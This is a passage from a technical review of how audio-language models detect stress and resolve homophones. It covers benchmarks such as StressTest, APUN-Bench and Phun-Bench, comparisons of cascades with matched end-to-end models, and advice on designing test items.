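Speakers do seem to stress words differently depending on what is in focus. Breen, Fedorenko and colleagues (2010), in *Acoustic Correlates of Information Structure*, used questions to control which part of a sentence was in focus. Speakers made the focused word louder, longer and higher in pitch. They also made the object louder, longer and higher when it alone was in focus than when the whole event was. When speakers knew that their sentences could be ambiguous, they also marked contrast, making contrasted words louder and longer but lower in pitch than other focused words. A model that equated stress with high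 pitch would therefore underestimate the stress on some of the clearest contrasts. Yosha and colleagues also list vowel quality as a cue.

### How StressTest works

For StressTest, people fluent in English wrote sentences whose meaning depends on stress. They could consult published examples and use language models for ideas, but they had to write and check the sentences themselves, and at least one other person verified each sample. A professional actor then recorded every reading in a studio. There are 101 sentences, 85 with two readings and 16 with three, for a total of 218 recordings.

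Using an actor avoided a weakness of synthetic speech. In *Knowing What to Stress*, Turetzky, Dekel and colleagues (2026) told two synthesisers, CosyVoice 3 and GPT-4o-mini-TTS, which word to stress, but an automatic detector found stress on that word only about 52% of the time. However, StressTest has only one actor, so it can't show whether a model copes with other voices. Yosha and colleagues therefore added a second set, StressPresso, with 202 existing recordings by four speakers. Its answers are less certain because annotators had to infer the intended meaning from the recordings.

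In the main task, the model receives a recording and two written meanings, and must choose the meaning the speaker most likely intended. The prompt includes an instruction to base the choice on the stressed words. GPT-4o reads the reply only to identify which option the model chose. For comparison, three people answered the same questions about each of 100 recordings from each set.

| | StressTest | StressPresso |
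|---|---|---|
| People | 92.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 77.5% | 72.7% |
| gpt-4o-audio (2024) | 68.8% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 56.8% | 52.9% |
| SALMONN (2023) | 55.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal (2025) | 52.2% | 50.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni (2024) | 49.5% | 52.9% |

The three listeners' majority answer was right 96% of the time on both sets, so the recordings are clear enough. The comparison includes no models from 2026.

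Unlike Guo and colleagues' Mandarin stress items, StressTest includes every reading of each sentence, so a model that ignores the sound can't score much above 50%. At most, it can get one item right for each of the 85 sentences with two readings and two for each of the 16 with three, because it never picks the reading it ranks lowest. Its best possible score is therefore (85 + 32)/218, or about 54%.

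With 218 recordings, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the bottom five models are at or close to chance. The top three clearly used some information from the sound. If they used the stress in some cases and relied on the words alone in the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the stress about 55% of the time, gpt-4o-audio 38% and Qwen3-Omni 29%. The same calculation gives 85% for people.

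### Naming the stressed word

In the second task, the model receives the recording and its correct transcript and has to list the words that the actor stressed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1 of the general-purpose models, at only 48.5%. It found 74.9% of the stressed words, but just 35.9% of the words it named were correct, because it named about two words for every one that the actor had stressed. gpt-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni had an F1 of about 46% and also named too many words. Qwen2-Audio scored 33.1%, about what a model would get by naming all five words of "I didn't take your book" when only one was stressed.

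WhiStress, a detector that Yosha and other colleagues built on Whisper specifically for this task, reached 88.3%.

Yosha and colleagues suggest that Gemini can do better at choosing the meaning than at naming the stressed word because the answer options help. If it has narrowed the stressed word to "I" or "your", and the two meanings offered correspond to stress on "your" and "book", it can rule out "I" and answer correctly.

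They also ran a version without answer options, in which a language model rated each answer from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.82 on StressTest and gpt-4o-audio 3.09. But Qwen2-Audio, which had performed at chance when choosing between meanings, scored 2.84, higher than Qwen3-Omni's 2.51. The marking instructions may explain this. In their worked example, the speaker stresses "call" in "I asked you to call her yesterday", and an answer earns 3 points for saying that the speaker is reminding the listener to contact her. A model could give that answer from the words alone, so a middling score is weak evidence of whether it used the stress.

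### Detecting stress and working out its meaning

A model that chooses the wrong meaning may have failed to detect the stress, or detected it but failed to infer what it implied. Yosha and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving GPT-4o a transcript with the stressed words marked, and no audio. It chose the right meaning for 86.2% of the StressTest items. When WhiStress, a stress detector, supplied the transcript and marks, GPT-4o scored 83.4%, so the detector's errors lowered the score by only 2.8 points. GPT-4o still scored 14.6 points higher than gpt-4o-audio, which worked directly from the audio.

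This shows that software can extract the stress from these recordings, and that a language model can usually infer the meaning from the stressed word. It doesn't show why gpt-4o-audio did worse. That model and the text version of GPT-4o may differ in training and reasoning ability, so some of the gap may not come from detecting stress.

A further control avoids this difficulty by comparing each audio model with itself. Yosha and colleagues gave the models the recordings as before, but added the correct transcript and the stressed words in writing:

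| | Recording only | With transcript and stress in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.5% | 98.1% |
| gpt-4o-audio | 68.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 64.6% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 49.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.2% | 60.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes when it was given the stressed word, so nearly all its errors came from failing to detect the stress in the audio. The same failure caused more than half of the errors by gpt-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni. Qwen2-Audio improved little when given the stressed word, so better stress detection alone wouldn't have helped it much. Transcription errors played a small part, since giving the first three models only the stressed words, without the transcript, lowered their scores by at most 3.2 points.

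Text models were already known to have difficulty working out what stress implies. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand the Implication of Emphasized Sentences in Dialogue?*, put quotation marks around the emphasised word in written dialogues and asked models what the speaker was implying. People rated the answers from 0 to 5, and the best model, Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged 3.73. In one dialogue, a customer who has been told where to find the shopping carts says "but there isn't a single one right now", stressing "single". The model took this to mean the customer wanted a cart for individual use. Gemini's 98.1% suggests that the best models had largely overcome this difficulty by 2025, at least with two meanings to choose from.

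Marking the stress first also worked better on a second test, *StressTransfer* (2025), which measures whether a translation from speech keeps the emphasis on the right words. WhiStress combined with a text model of only 3 billion parameters scored 72.9%, against 68.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.4% for GPT-4o working from the speech. But an audio model can learn to do without the separate detector. A version of Qwen2-Audio that Yosha and colleagues fine-tuned on stress scored 86.2% on StressTest.

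The stress detector WhiStress may be less useful outside the studio. When Turetzky and colleagues asked three people to mark the stressed words in 50 synthetic utterances, the detector's F1 against the majority was only 0.48. Agreement among the listeners was also low (kappa 0.36). A caller may not stress words as clearly as an actor who has to convey a particular meaning.

The controls also don't show where an audio model loses the stress. Encoding the sound can already remove some of it. In *EmphAssess*, De Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues (2023) converted synthetic speech into the discrete units of a speech model called GSLM and then back into speech, without generating anything new. The emphasis survived with an F1 of 42%, compared with the 89% maximum their scoring method could give.

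### How much emphasis the words predict

Bolinger's title raises the measurable question of how well a reader who isn't a mind-reader can guess the emphasis. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) tested this with English audiobooks. Software had combined each word's pitch, energy and duration into a score and sorted the words into three levels: not prominent, prominent and very prominent. Text models had to predict the level from the words, and speech models from the recording.

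| | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Always "not prominent" | 48.0% |
| The level each word most often has | 62.0% |
| Best text model | 68.8% |
| Best speech model (a classifier on Whisper's encoder) | 84.7% |
| The labelling software, run again | 91.4% |

The text models' performance came mostly from differences between individual words, since words like "the" are rarely prominent and words like "never" often are. Model size made little difference. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, reached 68.5%, and no text model exceeded 68.8%, although the largest had about 30 billion parameters. Training BERT-base on a tenth of the data lowered its score by only 1.6 points.

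Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the limit lies in the text, because readers make different choices. Where two people had read the same passage, they gave only 63.8% of the words the same level. A text model can do better than that by predicting the most popular choice. If 80% of readers would stress a word and 20% wouldn't, two random readers agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but always predicting stress is right 80% of the time. In general, if the possible levels of a word have probabilities p, then

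Σp² ≤ max p ≤ √(Σp²)

where the left side is how often two readers agree, and the middle is the best score possible from text. With agreement at 63.8%, the best possible score lies between 63.8% and 79.9%. The text models' 68.8% is in the lower half of that range, so a better one could still gain up to 11 points. The agreement of so many different models is a good reason to doubt that it would, but the calculation doesn't rule it out.

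The recordings clearly supplied information that the words did not. On the words that every text model got wrong, the best speech model was right 58.9% of the time. When two people had read the same sentence, the speech model's predictions matched the reader in the recording on 80.3% of the words and the other reader on 65.8%. A text model, which gets the same input for both readers, matched the two about equally often.

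Some of the speech models' lead comes from the labels, which the software calculated from the same audio. Prominence in an audiobook is also broader than the stress in "I didn't take YOUR book", and most of it implies no contrast.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also asked Qwen2-Audio directly for the prominence level of each word. It got 39.2% right with the recording and 43.1% without it, both worse than always answering "not prominent". Yet a classifier trained on the states of its audio encoder got 84.2%, so the encoder contains the information but the model's answers don't reflect it. However, the prompted scores are weak evidence about the model's use of sound, because it could barely do the task. In free-form answers about 20 sentences with the recording, it mostly repeated the numbered words and gave no levels.

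### Why predictable stress looks like listening

A lookup table that gives each word its usual level of prominence is right 80.7% of the time when the task is only to decide whether a word is prominent. It uses neither the recording nor the rest of the sentence. An audio-language model could get the same score from the words alone, so that score would not show that it detects stress in the audio.

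Text models also have a default similar to the Nuclear Stress Rule. GPT-4o gave the highest stress level to the last word in 81.4% of the utterances, while the readers did so in 31.9%. A model that applied this default to recordings would be right only when the speaker followed it, and would miss the departures, which often occur when stress carries meaning.

Conversation makes stress more predictable still. Turetzky and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5 mini, generate sentences, each with two contexts that call for different stress, and kept 113 of them. "She published the essay in the winter issue" needs stress on "winter" if somebody thought the essay ran in the spring, and on "published" if somebody thought she had only sent a draft. Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), working only from text, picked the intended word 88.1% of the time. Three people who tried a sample of the items got 80% to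 94%. (The researchers had kept only items on which two other language models agreed about the stress, so ordinary conversation is probably harder to predict.)

A voice assistant that received such a conversation as audio could respond correctly to nearly every stressed word without using the stress. Scoring by pairs catches a model that always picks the same word, but Claude still got both members of a pair right 76.1% of the time, because the context indicated when to switch. To rule this out, a tester has to keep both the sentence and the context the same and change only the stress. Lin and Lee's written dialogues already emphasise different words in the same sentence after the same conversation, and would only need recordings in place of the quotation marks.

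## Testing homophones

Listeners can use intonation, pauses and stress to resolve ambiguous wording, but they have to use context to tell homophones apart because the words sound the same. A model that confuses "wait" and "weight" may still be very good at detecting pitch and timing. The error may come from committing to a spelling too early, using the context poorly, or not knowing that the two words sound alike.

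Several benchmarks group homophones with tasks that depend on sound. ADU-Bench averages homophone scores with those for intonation and pauses, C3 includes homophones in its phonological score, and *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), which measures how well models use acoustic information, includes homophone-based reasoning. A model could improve on the homophone items just by getting better at using context.

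### How a wrong spelling spreads

Suppose a patient phones a clinic that uses a cascade to answer calls.

1. The caller says "I'm calling about my weight". Many callers ask about waiting times, so the recogniser gives "wait" a probability of 60% and "weight" 40%.
2. It can output only one spelling, so it writes "I'm calling about my wait".
3. The caller adds "I've put on ten kilos since March", which the recogniser transcribes correctly.
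4. The language model receives both sentences and apologises for the length of the waiting list.

The second sentence contained enough information to correct the mistake. If a caller who means "weight" is 20 times as likely to mention gaining ten kilos as one who means "wait", the odds become 40 × 20 to 60 × 1, and the probability of "weight" rises to 93%. But the language model never received the initial 40% probability of "weight". It can still recover if it detects a possible error and identifies "weight" as an alternative. A cascade that passed on both spellings with their probabilities would make this easier. An audio-language model could also retain both possibilities, because the vectors it receives don't have to specify a spelling.

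Speech recognisers favour common spellings. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two recognisers on 85,706 homophones in recorded Mandarin. Whisper-v3 got 6.4% of the characters wrong when the correct spelling was common and 24.7% when it was uncommon. For Qwen3-ASR, the figures were 2.2% and 13.6%.

They then tried to repair the transcripts. Their software marked suspicious words, a language model proposed two alternatives, and a Chinese text model chose the version that read most naturally, keeping the original unless an alternative was clearly better. This lowered both of Whisper's error rates. With Qwen3-ASR, errors on uncommon spellings fell to 12.9%, but errors on common ones rose to 3.4%. Common spellings were seven times as frequent in the data, so Qwen3-ASR's overall error rate rose from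 3.6% to about 4.6%. A repair step can therefore do harm if the recogniser is already good. (Some of the remaining errors were harmless, such as writing 部分, "part", where the reference had the variant spelling 部份.)

### Where a recogniser uses the context

An earlier study, *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023), looked at how recognisers get such words right. It used the French words *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books"), which sound the same. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), only the article *les* shows that the noun is plural. The researchers collected 1,000 recordings in which a singular or plural cue like this determined the spelling of a later word.

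Mohebbi and colleagues compared two designs of speech recogniser. The XLSR models produce text directly from an encoder. Whisper also has a decoder, which generates the transcript piece by piece and can use the text it has already produced. When the researchers replaced the cue word in the audio with silence, the XLSR models became much less confident of the homophone's correct spelling, but Whisper's confidence hardly changed. It dropped sharply when they left the audio intact and hid the written cue from the decoder.

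Whisper therefore chooses between *livre* and *livres* mostly from its own transcript. If it mistranscribes the article as *le*, it will probably leave the *s* off the noun too. In audio-language models that use Whisper's encoder without its decoder, the language model has to make much of this choice instead. That could be an advantage, since it may have a whole conversation as context.

The recordings included only sentences that all five models had transcribed correctly, so they can't show what happens when a recogniser fails. The cue was also a single word, usually just before the noun, whereas the mention of kilos in the clinic example came a sentence later. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) describes a more general test for encoders. It takes three spoken words with the same pronunciation, two of which are the same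 word, and checks whether those two have the more similar internal states, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

### Pairs that resemble homophones

Benchmarks often mix true homophones with pairs that people can tell apart by ear. The difference matters because only some of these pairs test hearing:

| Pair | Sound | Spelling | What settles the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wait" / "weight" | Same | Different | Context |
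| "ice cream" / "I scream" | Slightly different | Different | Context, with some help from the sound |
| *huāshì* (flower market) / *huàshì* (art studio) | Different tone | Different | Tone |
| 背 as *bēi* (carry on one's back) / *bèi* (behind someone's back) | Different tone | Same | Tone, or context |

"Ice cream" and "I scream" have the same sequence of consonants and vowels but a different word boundary. In careful speech, a small puff of air follows the "c" in "cream" but is largely absent in "scream". In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) class the pair as phonological ambiguity and use phonetic transcriptions to confirm such cases. A broad transcription leaves out details like the puff of air, so two phrases with matching transcriptions may still sound different. C3 has a similar pair, "a nice man" and "an ice man", which Ma and colleagues list as an example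 of words that sound the same but are spelled differently.

One C3 item describes two brothers, one who works at a flower market (*huāshì*) and one who works at an art studio (*huàshì*). The two Chinese words have the same consonants and vowels, but the first syllable has a high, level pitch in *huāshì* and a falling pitch in *huàshì*. For a Mandarin speaker, they differ as clearly as "bat" and "bet" do in English. A model that confuses them may well have failed to detect the difference in pitch.

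The character 背 is the opposite of a homophone, because it has one spelling and two pronunciations. In another C3 item, a mother collects scrap while carrying her young son on her back (*bēi*), and when he is older she does it without his knowledge (*bèi*). Both words are written with the same character, so the audio carries information that the transcript lacks, as in DEBATE's pronunciation task. C3 also has a true homophone, *zhànzhe*, which can mean "standing" or "dipping". In that item, people without stools eat their dumplings standing, and people with vinegar eat them dipped. A listener can tell the two meanings apart only from the mentions of stools and vinegar.

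### Time and thyme

Even true homophones may differ slightly in duration. In *Time and Thyme Are not Homophones*, Gahl (2008) measured 80,179 spoken words from 223 homophone pairs in 240 hours of American telephone conversations. The rarer word of each pair lasted 396 milliseconds on average, and the more common one lasted 368.

Rare words might last longer for other reasons, such as occurring more often before a pause. Gahl therefore built a statistical model that included speaking rate, pauses, how predictable the word was from its neighbour, how often it was used as a noun and how regular its spelling was. Together with the duration of the other word in the pair, these factors explained 43% of the variation in the duration of the more common words. Adding word frequency raised this to 48%.

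Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found no difference. Some found one only under certain conditions, such as when speakers read lists of words grouped by frequency rather than mixed lists. Later, *Cut (n) and cut (v) are not homophones* (2017) reported that frequency also affects pairs that share a spelling, such as "cut" as a noun and as a verb. Lohmann (2018), in *Time and thyme are not homophones*, reanalysed Gahl's data, and Gahl and Baayen (2024), in *Time and thyme again*, returned to how word duration relates to the way the mind stores words.

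The difference is too small to help a listener much. Gahl's test statistic implies that the average difference was about 0.21 times the standard deviation across pairs. If the differences follow a bell curve, the rarer word was longer in only about 58% of pairs, even after averaging over all its recordings. A single recording would be a much weaker clue. But a classifier trained on thousands of recordings might learn to use the difference, so a tester who wants the sound to give no information should use the same recording for both meanings.

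### How common homophones are

Ma and colleagues found that 7.05% of the English words and 97.94% of the Chinese characters in recorded conversations had homophones, and that 99.25% of the characters had a counterpart that differed only in tone. The first two figures aren't comparable, because one counts words and the other characters. Most Chinese characters represent a single syllable, and many words have two or more. The syllable *shì* can be written in many ways, but the word *huàshì* in far fewer. A count of Chinese words would therefore give a much lower figure and better reflect what a listener has to deal with.

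It is also unclear whether the English figure of 7.05% counts each distinct word once or every time somebody says it. Gahl's data suggest that it counts each word once. In her conversations, thirteen function words with homophones, such as "in", "but" and "so", occurred about 189,000 times, and "know" occurred another 48,000 times. Those fourteen words alone make up about 8% of the roughly three million words in the transcript, so Ma and colleagues would probably have got a higher figure if they had counted every occurrence in similar conversations.

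Other sources give different figures. Jin and colleagues cite one of 62.2% for Chinese characters, and *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 2 to 3% of the English vocabulary is homophonous. Grammar nearly always rules out the wrong word, such as "butt" for "but" or "inn" for "in". Measuring how often homophones cause trouble would require counting the cases in which both spellings fit the sentence.

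### Spoken puns

Puns are a convenient source of such cases, since a joke like "The boating store had its best sail ever" works only if both "sail" and "sale" fit. Su and colleagues used puns to build APUN-Bench (March 2026), which has 4,434 audio clips. About four-fifths are synthetic readings of written puns and ordinary sentences. The rest are real speech, including recordings from a pun competition in Texas. In three stages, a model has to decide whether a clip contains a pun, find the word that carries it, and work out the second meaning.

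The test covered ten audio-language models and four cascades. Puns make up 67% of the synthetic clips, so a program that always answered "pun" would score 67% in the first stage. GPT-4o-Audio scored higher than that, at 78.0%, but Qwen2-Audio scored only 45.8%.

In the third stage, the model had to name the other word. These are selected results for puns on exact homophones:

| System | Synthetic speech | Real speech |
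|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 98.4% | 84.9% |
| Whisper + Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 92.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o-Audio (2024) | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 60.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 27.0% | 26.0% |

Gemini did about equally well with the audio and with Whisper's transcript, as expected if the sound can't distinguish the two words. GPT-4o did much better with a transcript of the synthetic clips than its audio version did with the clips. The text model may reason better, and its training data may also include some of the puns, which come from a collection published in 2017. The real clips include only 72 such puns, too few to rank the top four systems.

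On ADU-Bench's homophones, GPT-4o's audio version had instead beaten a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4. The instructions may explain part of the reversal. An instruction to explain a pun indicates that there is a second word, so a system can search for it even if the recogniser transcribed only "sale". An ordinary conversation would not prompt that search.

Puns that only nearly match in sound were harder. Whisper with GPT-4o scored 67.0% on the synthetic ones, and GPT-4o-Audio scored 59.1%. Su and colleagues point out that a four-letter English word differs by a single sound from about ten other words on average, which gives a model many more candidates to consider.

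The second stage's marking has a weakness that particularly affects exact homophones. The strict version requires the model to name the annotated pun word, so a model that answers "sale" when the annotation is "sail" gets no credit, although the recording gives no reason to prefer either spelling. GPT-4o-Audio scored 56.6% by this method and 76.0% by a more lenient one that accepts any answer that sounds like the right word. Su and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models transcribe pun words poorly, but some of it may come from arbitrary spellings.

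### Knowing which words sound alike

To get from "sale" to "sail", a language model has to know that they sound the same, even though it may have learned only from text. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tests this knowledge in written Chinese. Models must recover familiar four-character idioms whose characters have been replaced with others that have the same pronunciation. For example, 人杰地灵, an idiom about a place that produces outstanding people, becomes the meaningless 仁截帝聆. Both are pronounced *rén jié dì líng*.

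Three Chinese students scored nearly 100% on this task. GPT-4o (2024) scored 61.8% and DeepSeek-V3 (2024) scored 66.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 97.7%, almost as high as the students.

DeepSeek-V3 had the necessary knowledge. When Yue and colleagues split the task in two, it gave the correct pronunciation for every altered idiom and identified the right idiom from 99.6% of the pronunciations. When it had to do both in one step, it failed a third of the time. Yue and colleagues conclude that language models don't link words directly by sound, and that reasoning helps because it lets them write out the pronunciation first.

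A second task used puns in complete sentences. DeepSeek-V3 found the pun word in 98.0% of them but recovered the intended word in only 78.2%. DeepSeek-R1 recovered it in 81.3%, so reasoning didn't fully solve this version. People again scored close to 100%, though each human score is based on only 50 to 100 items.

Text models' knowledge of speech sounds also appears weak in English. For *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about sound and gave them to text models in March 2026. They report that open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on phonetics than on every other category. Most of these models failed questions such as which pair of words are homophones. Lu and colleagues argue that people learn from everyday speech that "flour" and "flower"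 sound alike, while training on text gives a model little basis for connecting them.

The gap between phonetic and other knowledge varies by model and category. Llama-3.1-8B (2024) got 58.5% of the phonetic questions right and between 69.5% and 75.6% in four other categories, but only 56.4% on technical questions about audio. The phonetic questions cover rhyme and syllables as well as homophones. The leading commercial models of 2025 scored at most about four points lower on phonetic questions than they did overall, but three of them had helped to write the questions, which probably raised their scores.

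This knowledge matters most in a cascade. If a recipe is transcribed as "two cups of flower", the language model needs to know which other words sound like "flower". An audio-language model starts from the sound, so it could in principle reach "flour" without ever considering "flower". In practice, it may still rely on text. Yue and colleagues also asked Qwen3-Omni-Flash (2025) which recorded words sounded most alike. In its written reasoning, the model often began by transcribing the words, then compared their spellings in pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Roman letters.

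### Writing an item with one right answer

A good test item for homophones pairs a sentence that fits either word with a context that allows only one. For example, "The wait was more than I expected" and "The weight was more than I expected" sound the same. One version of the item could begin "I joined the queue at nine and reached the counter at two", and the other "I put the parcel on the scales". The model has to decide whether the speaker means time or heaviness. Puns make poor test items for everyday understanding because the speaker intends both meanings.

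The words must be homophones in the speaker's accent. Gahl excluded "source" and "sauce", which sound alike in standard British English but not for most Americans. She also excluded words like "tear", which matches "tier" in only one of its two pronunciations. The tester should record the ambiguous sentence once and use that recording in both contexts, so neither duration nor stress can reveal the answer.

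Asking about the meaning instead of the spelling also helps. A written question can easily reveal the answer. One C3 item asks for the meaning of "a nice man", and if the model receives that question as text, the spelling rules out "an ice man". Listeners should agree almost unanimously when they have the context and split about evenly without it. Scoring by complete pairs, as with prosody, then reveals whether a model always chooses the more common word.

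If a model fails, three further checks in writing can narrow down the cause:

- Give it the correct transcript. If it now succeeds, it understands the question, and the trouble lies in getting from the sound to the right word.
- Give it a transcript with the wrong spelling, such as "I put the parcel on the scales. The wait was more than I expected." If it answers "time", it trusts the spelling over the context, so it would also inherit a recogniser's mistakes.
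- Ask it which common word sounds like "wait". If it can't answer, it may have failed to correct the spelling because it didn't know the alternative.

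## Comparing a model with one that reads only the transcript

A transcript can help diagnose a missed tone of voice as well as a confused homophone. If a model detects sarcasm no better from the recording than from the words in writing, the sound has not helped it. The full comparison takes three runs on the same items:

1. The audio-language model receives the recording.
2. The same model receives a correct transcript instead.
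3. A cascade receives the recording.

Equal scores in the first two runs don't prove that the model ignored the voice. Language models tend to reason less well about speech than about the same words in writing, so a model could gain five points from the tone and lose five because its input was spoken. The cascade in the third run makes its own transcript, so transcription errors can lower its score too.

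The prompt also has to be the same for audio and transcript. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested whether models could detect frustration in acted speech and in real calls to a clinical voice agent. Two frontier models together scored 4.9 percentage points higher with audio than with a transcript (95% interval 0.9 to 9.1). But the audio and transcript prompts directed the models to use different evidence, and the gain disappeared when the prompts were identical.

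### Matching the language model

If the cascade uses a different language model from the audio-language model, any gap in their scores could come from reasoning instead of hearing. Equal scores are also ambiguous. Suppose both systems get 60% on sarcasm. If the cascade has the stronger language model, the audio model may have used the tone of voice to make up for weaker reasoning. If the cascade has the weaker one, the audio model may have failed to benefit from its stronger language model. Billa therefore builds a matched cascade, which pairs a speech recogniser with the same language model that the audio-language model contains.

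*Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, the test of voice agents that act for a caller, handles the problem differently. It first compares each system with itself, then subtracts the same difference for a cascade:

(system with audio − system with transcript) − (cascade with audio − cascade with transcript)

The first bracket removes most of the effect of the system's reasoning ability, and the second removes the effect of transcription errors. A positive result suggests that the system used something beyond the words. In September 2026, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* found a reliably positive result for 11 of the 23 systems that could take the test. The 23 included seven production agents for live conversation, of which only one passed.

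### The Cascade Equivalence study

Billa's February 2026 study compared four audio-language models from 2024 and 2025 with five cascades, all of which used Whisper as the recogniser. Three were matched cascades for Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal. The other two combined Qwen2.5-7B with a large or a small version of Whisper, and Billa calls them the strong and weak cascades. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matched cascade because its language model isn't available separately, so Billa compared it with the strong cascade.

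The words nearly settle the answer in four of the six tasks: trivia, news topics, sentiment and common-sense questions. Synthetic voices read these aloud. The other two tasks used television recordings, with 2,610 utterances from *Friends* for emotion and the 690 MUStARD clips for sarcasm. These are the accuracies, leaving out trivia:

| | Strong cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
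|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% | 89.7% |
| Common sense | 79.3% | 70.5% | 62.8% | 61.1% | 80.2% |
| Emotion | 51.8% | 39.8% | 43.6% | 30.2% | 51.9% |
| Sarcasm | 60.0% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 61.0% | 68.1% |

The strong cascade, which had no access to the voice, beat all three open models on emotion by at least eight points. On sarcasm, Phi-4-Multimodal scored a point higher than the cascade, effectively a tie on 690 clips, although Billa writes that the open models did worse there too. Gemini's eight-point lead on sarcasm is too large to attribute to chance. It may come from the actors' delivery or from better judgement of written dialogue, since the systems in this table use different language models.

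Two systems can also reach the same accuracy by getting different items right. Billa therefore compared their answers item by item with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two systems give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each system gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On news topics, Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93. If both chose the four topics equally often, they would agree on 25% of items by chance, so a kappa of 0.93 would mean they agreed on about 95%.

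That is close to the most one could expect, since the strong and weak cascades, which differ only in the recogniser, agreed with each other at kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks that can be answered from the words alone. Ultravox agreed less with its matched cascade on common sense (0.78) and sentiment (0.75), and less still on sarcasm (0.55) and emotion (0.52).

When both systems got a news topic wrong, they also chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong topics at random. For example, both classified "iTunes selling Band Aid song" as business news instead of technology news. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcript was correct, so the error came from the language model's reasoning. A few errors came from mishearing, as when both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante" and missed the clue that the question was about Canada.

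Matching the language model had a large effect. On sarcasm, Ultravox's agreement with its matched cascade was a kappa of 0.55, compared with only 0.25 for the strong cascade. Someone who compared Ultravox only with the strong cascade could easily have attributed the low agreement to Ultravox's use of the audio.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with agreement of 0.85 on news, 0.54 on sentiment and 0.05 on sarcasm. Billa concludes that it processes speech differently from a cascade. But the cascade may have used a different language model from the one inside Qwen2-Audio. Billa used Qwen2-7B, whereas *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen2-Audio's language model as the older Qwen-7B-Chat. The number of layers supports that listing, because Billa took internal states from layer 31 of Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers. Part of the disagreement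 may therefore come from the difference in language models rather than from how Qwen2-Audio processes speech.

The high agreement is weaker evidence about prosody than it seems, because even a model that was excellent at detecting tone would agree with a cascade about news topics, where tone doesn't matter. Low agreement on sarcasm doesn't prove that a model uses the voice either. When the words leave the answer open, a small difference in the input can change it, and Qwen2-Audio's 52.8% accuracy on sarcasm is hardly better than guessing. Lower agreement together with higher accuracy than a matched cascade would be evidence that a model uses the voice, but none of the open models clearly showed this combination.

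Billa also found that cascades handled background noise better. With other voices as loud as the speaker, the strong cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the tasks that can be answered from the words alone, while Gemini lost 10.2 points on sentiment. But in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) beat an approximately matched cascade on spoken Korean questions. In clean audio, 76.1% of its answers were exactly right, compared with 72.3% for the cascade, and its average lead was larger in noise.

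### Transcript words inside the model

If Ultravox behaves like a cascade, something like a transcript may form inside it. Billa looked for one with the logit lens, which converts a layer's hidden states into tokens. At Ultravox's first layer, none of these tokens appeared in the correct transcript. The share that did was 8% at layer 20 and 34% at layer 31, the last layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23%, at layer 28.

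To test whether this text was enough to produce Ultravox's answers, Billa gave it to a separate copy of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B. On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox slightly better than the Whisper cascade did (kappa 0.943 against 0.933). A few words like "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, kappa fell to 0.14, and the copy got only 51.3% of answers right, compared with 84.2% for Ultravox. Ultravox must therefore have had information that the logit lens did not recover. This information need not be prosodic, because sentiment often depends on a small word such as "not".

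Billa then tried to remove the text from the model's internal states with LEACE, which deletes the directions that predict a concept so that no linear probe can find it. Erasing the directions that predicted the first word of the transcript reduced accuracy to between 0 and 0.3% on every task in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news by only 4 points.

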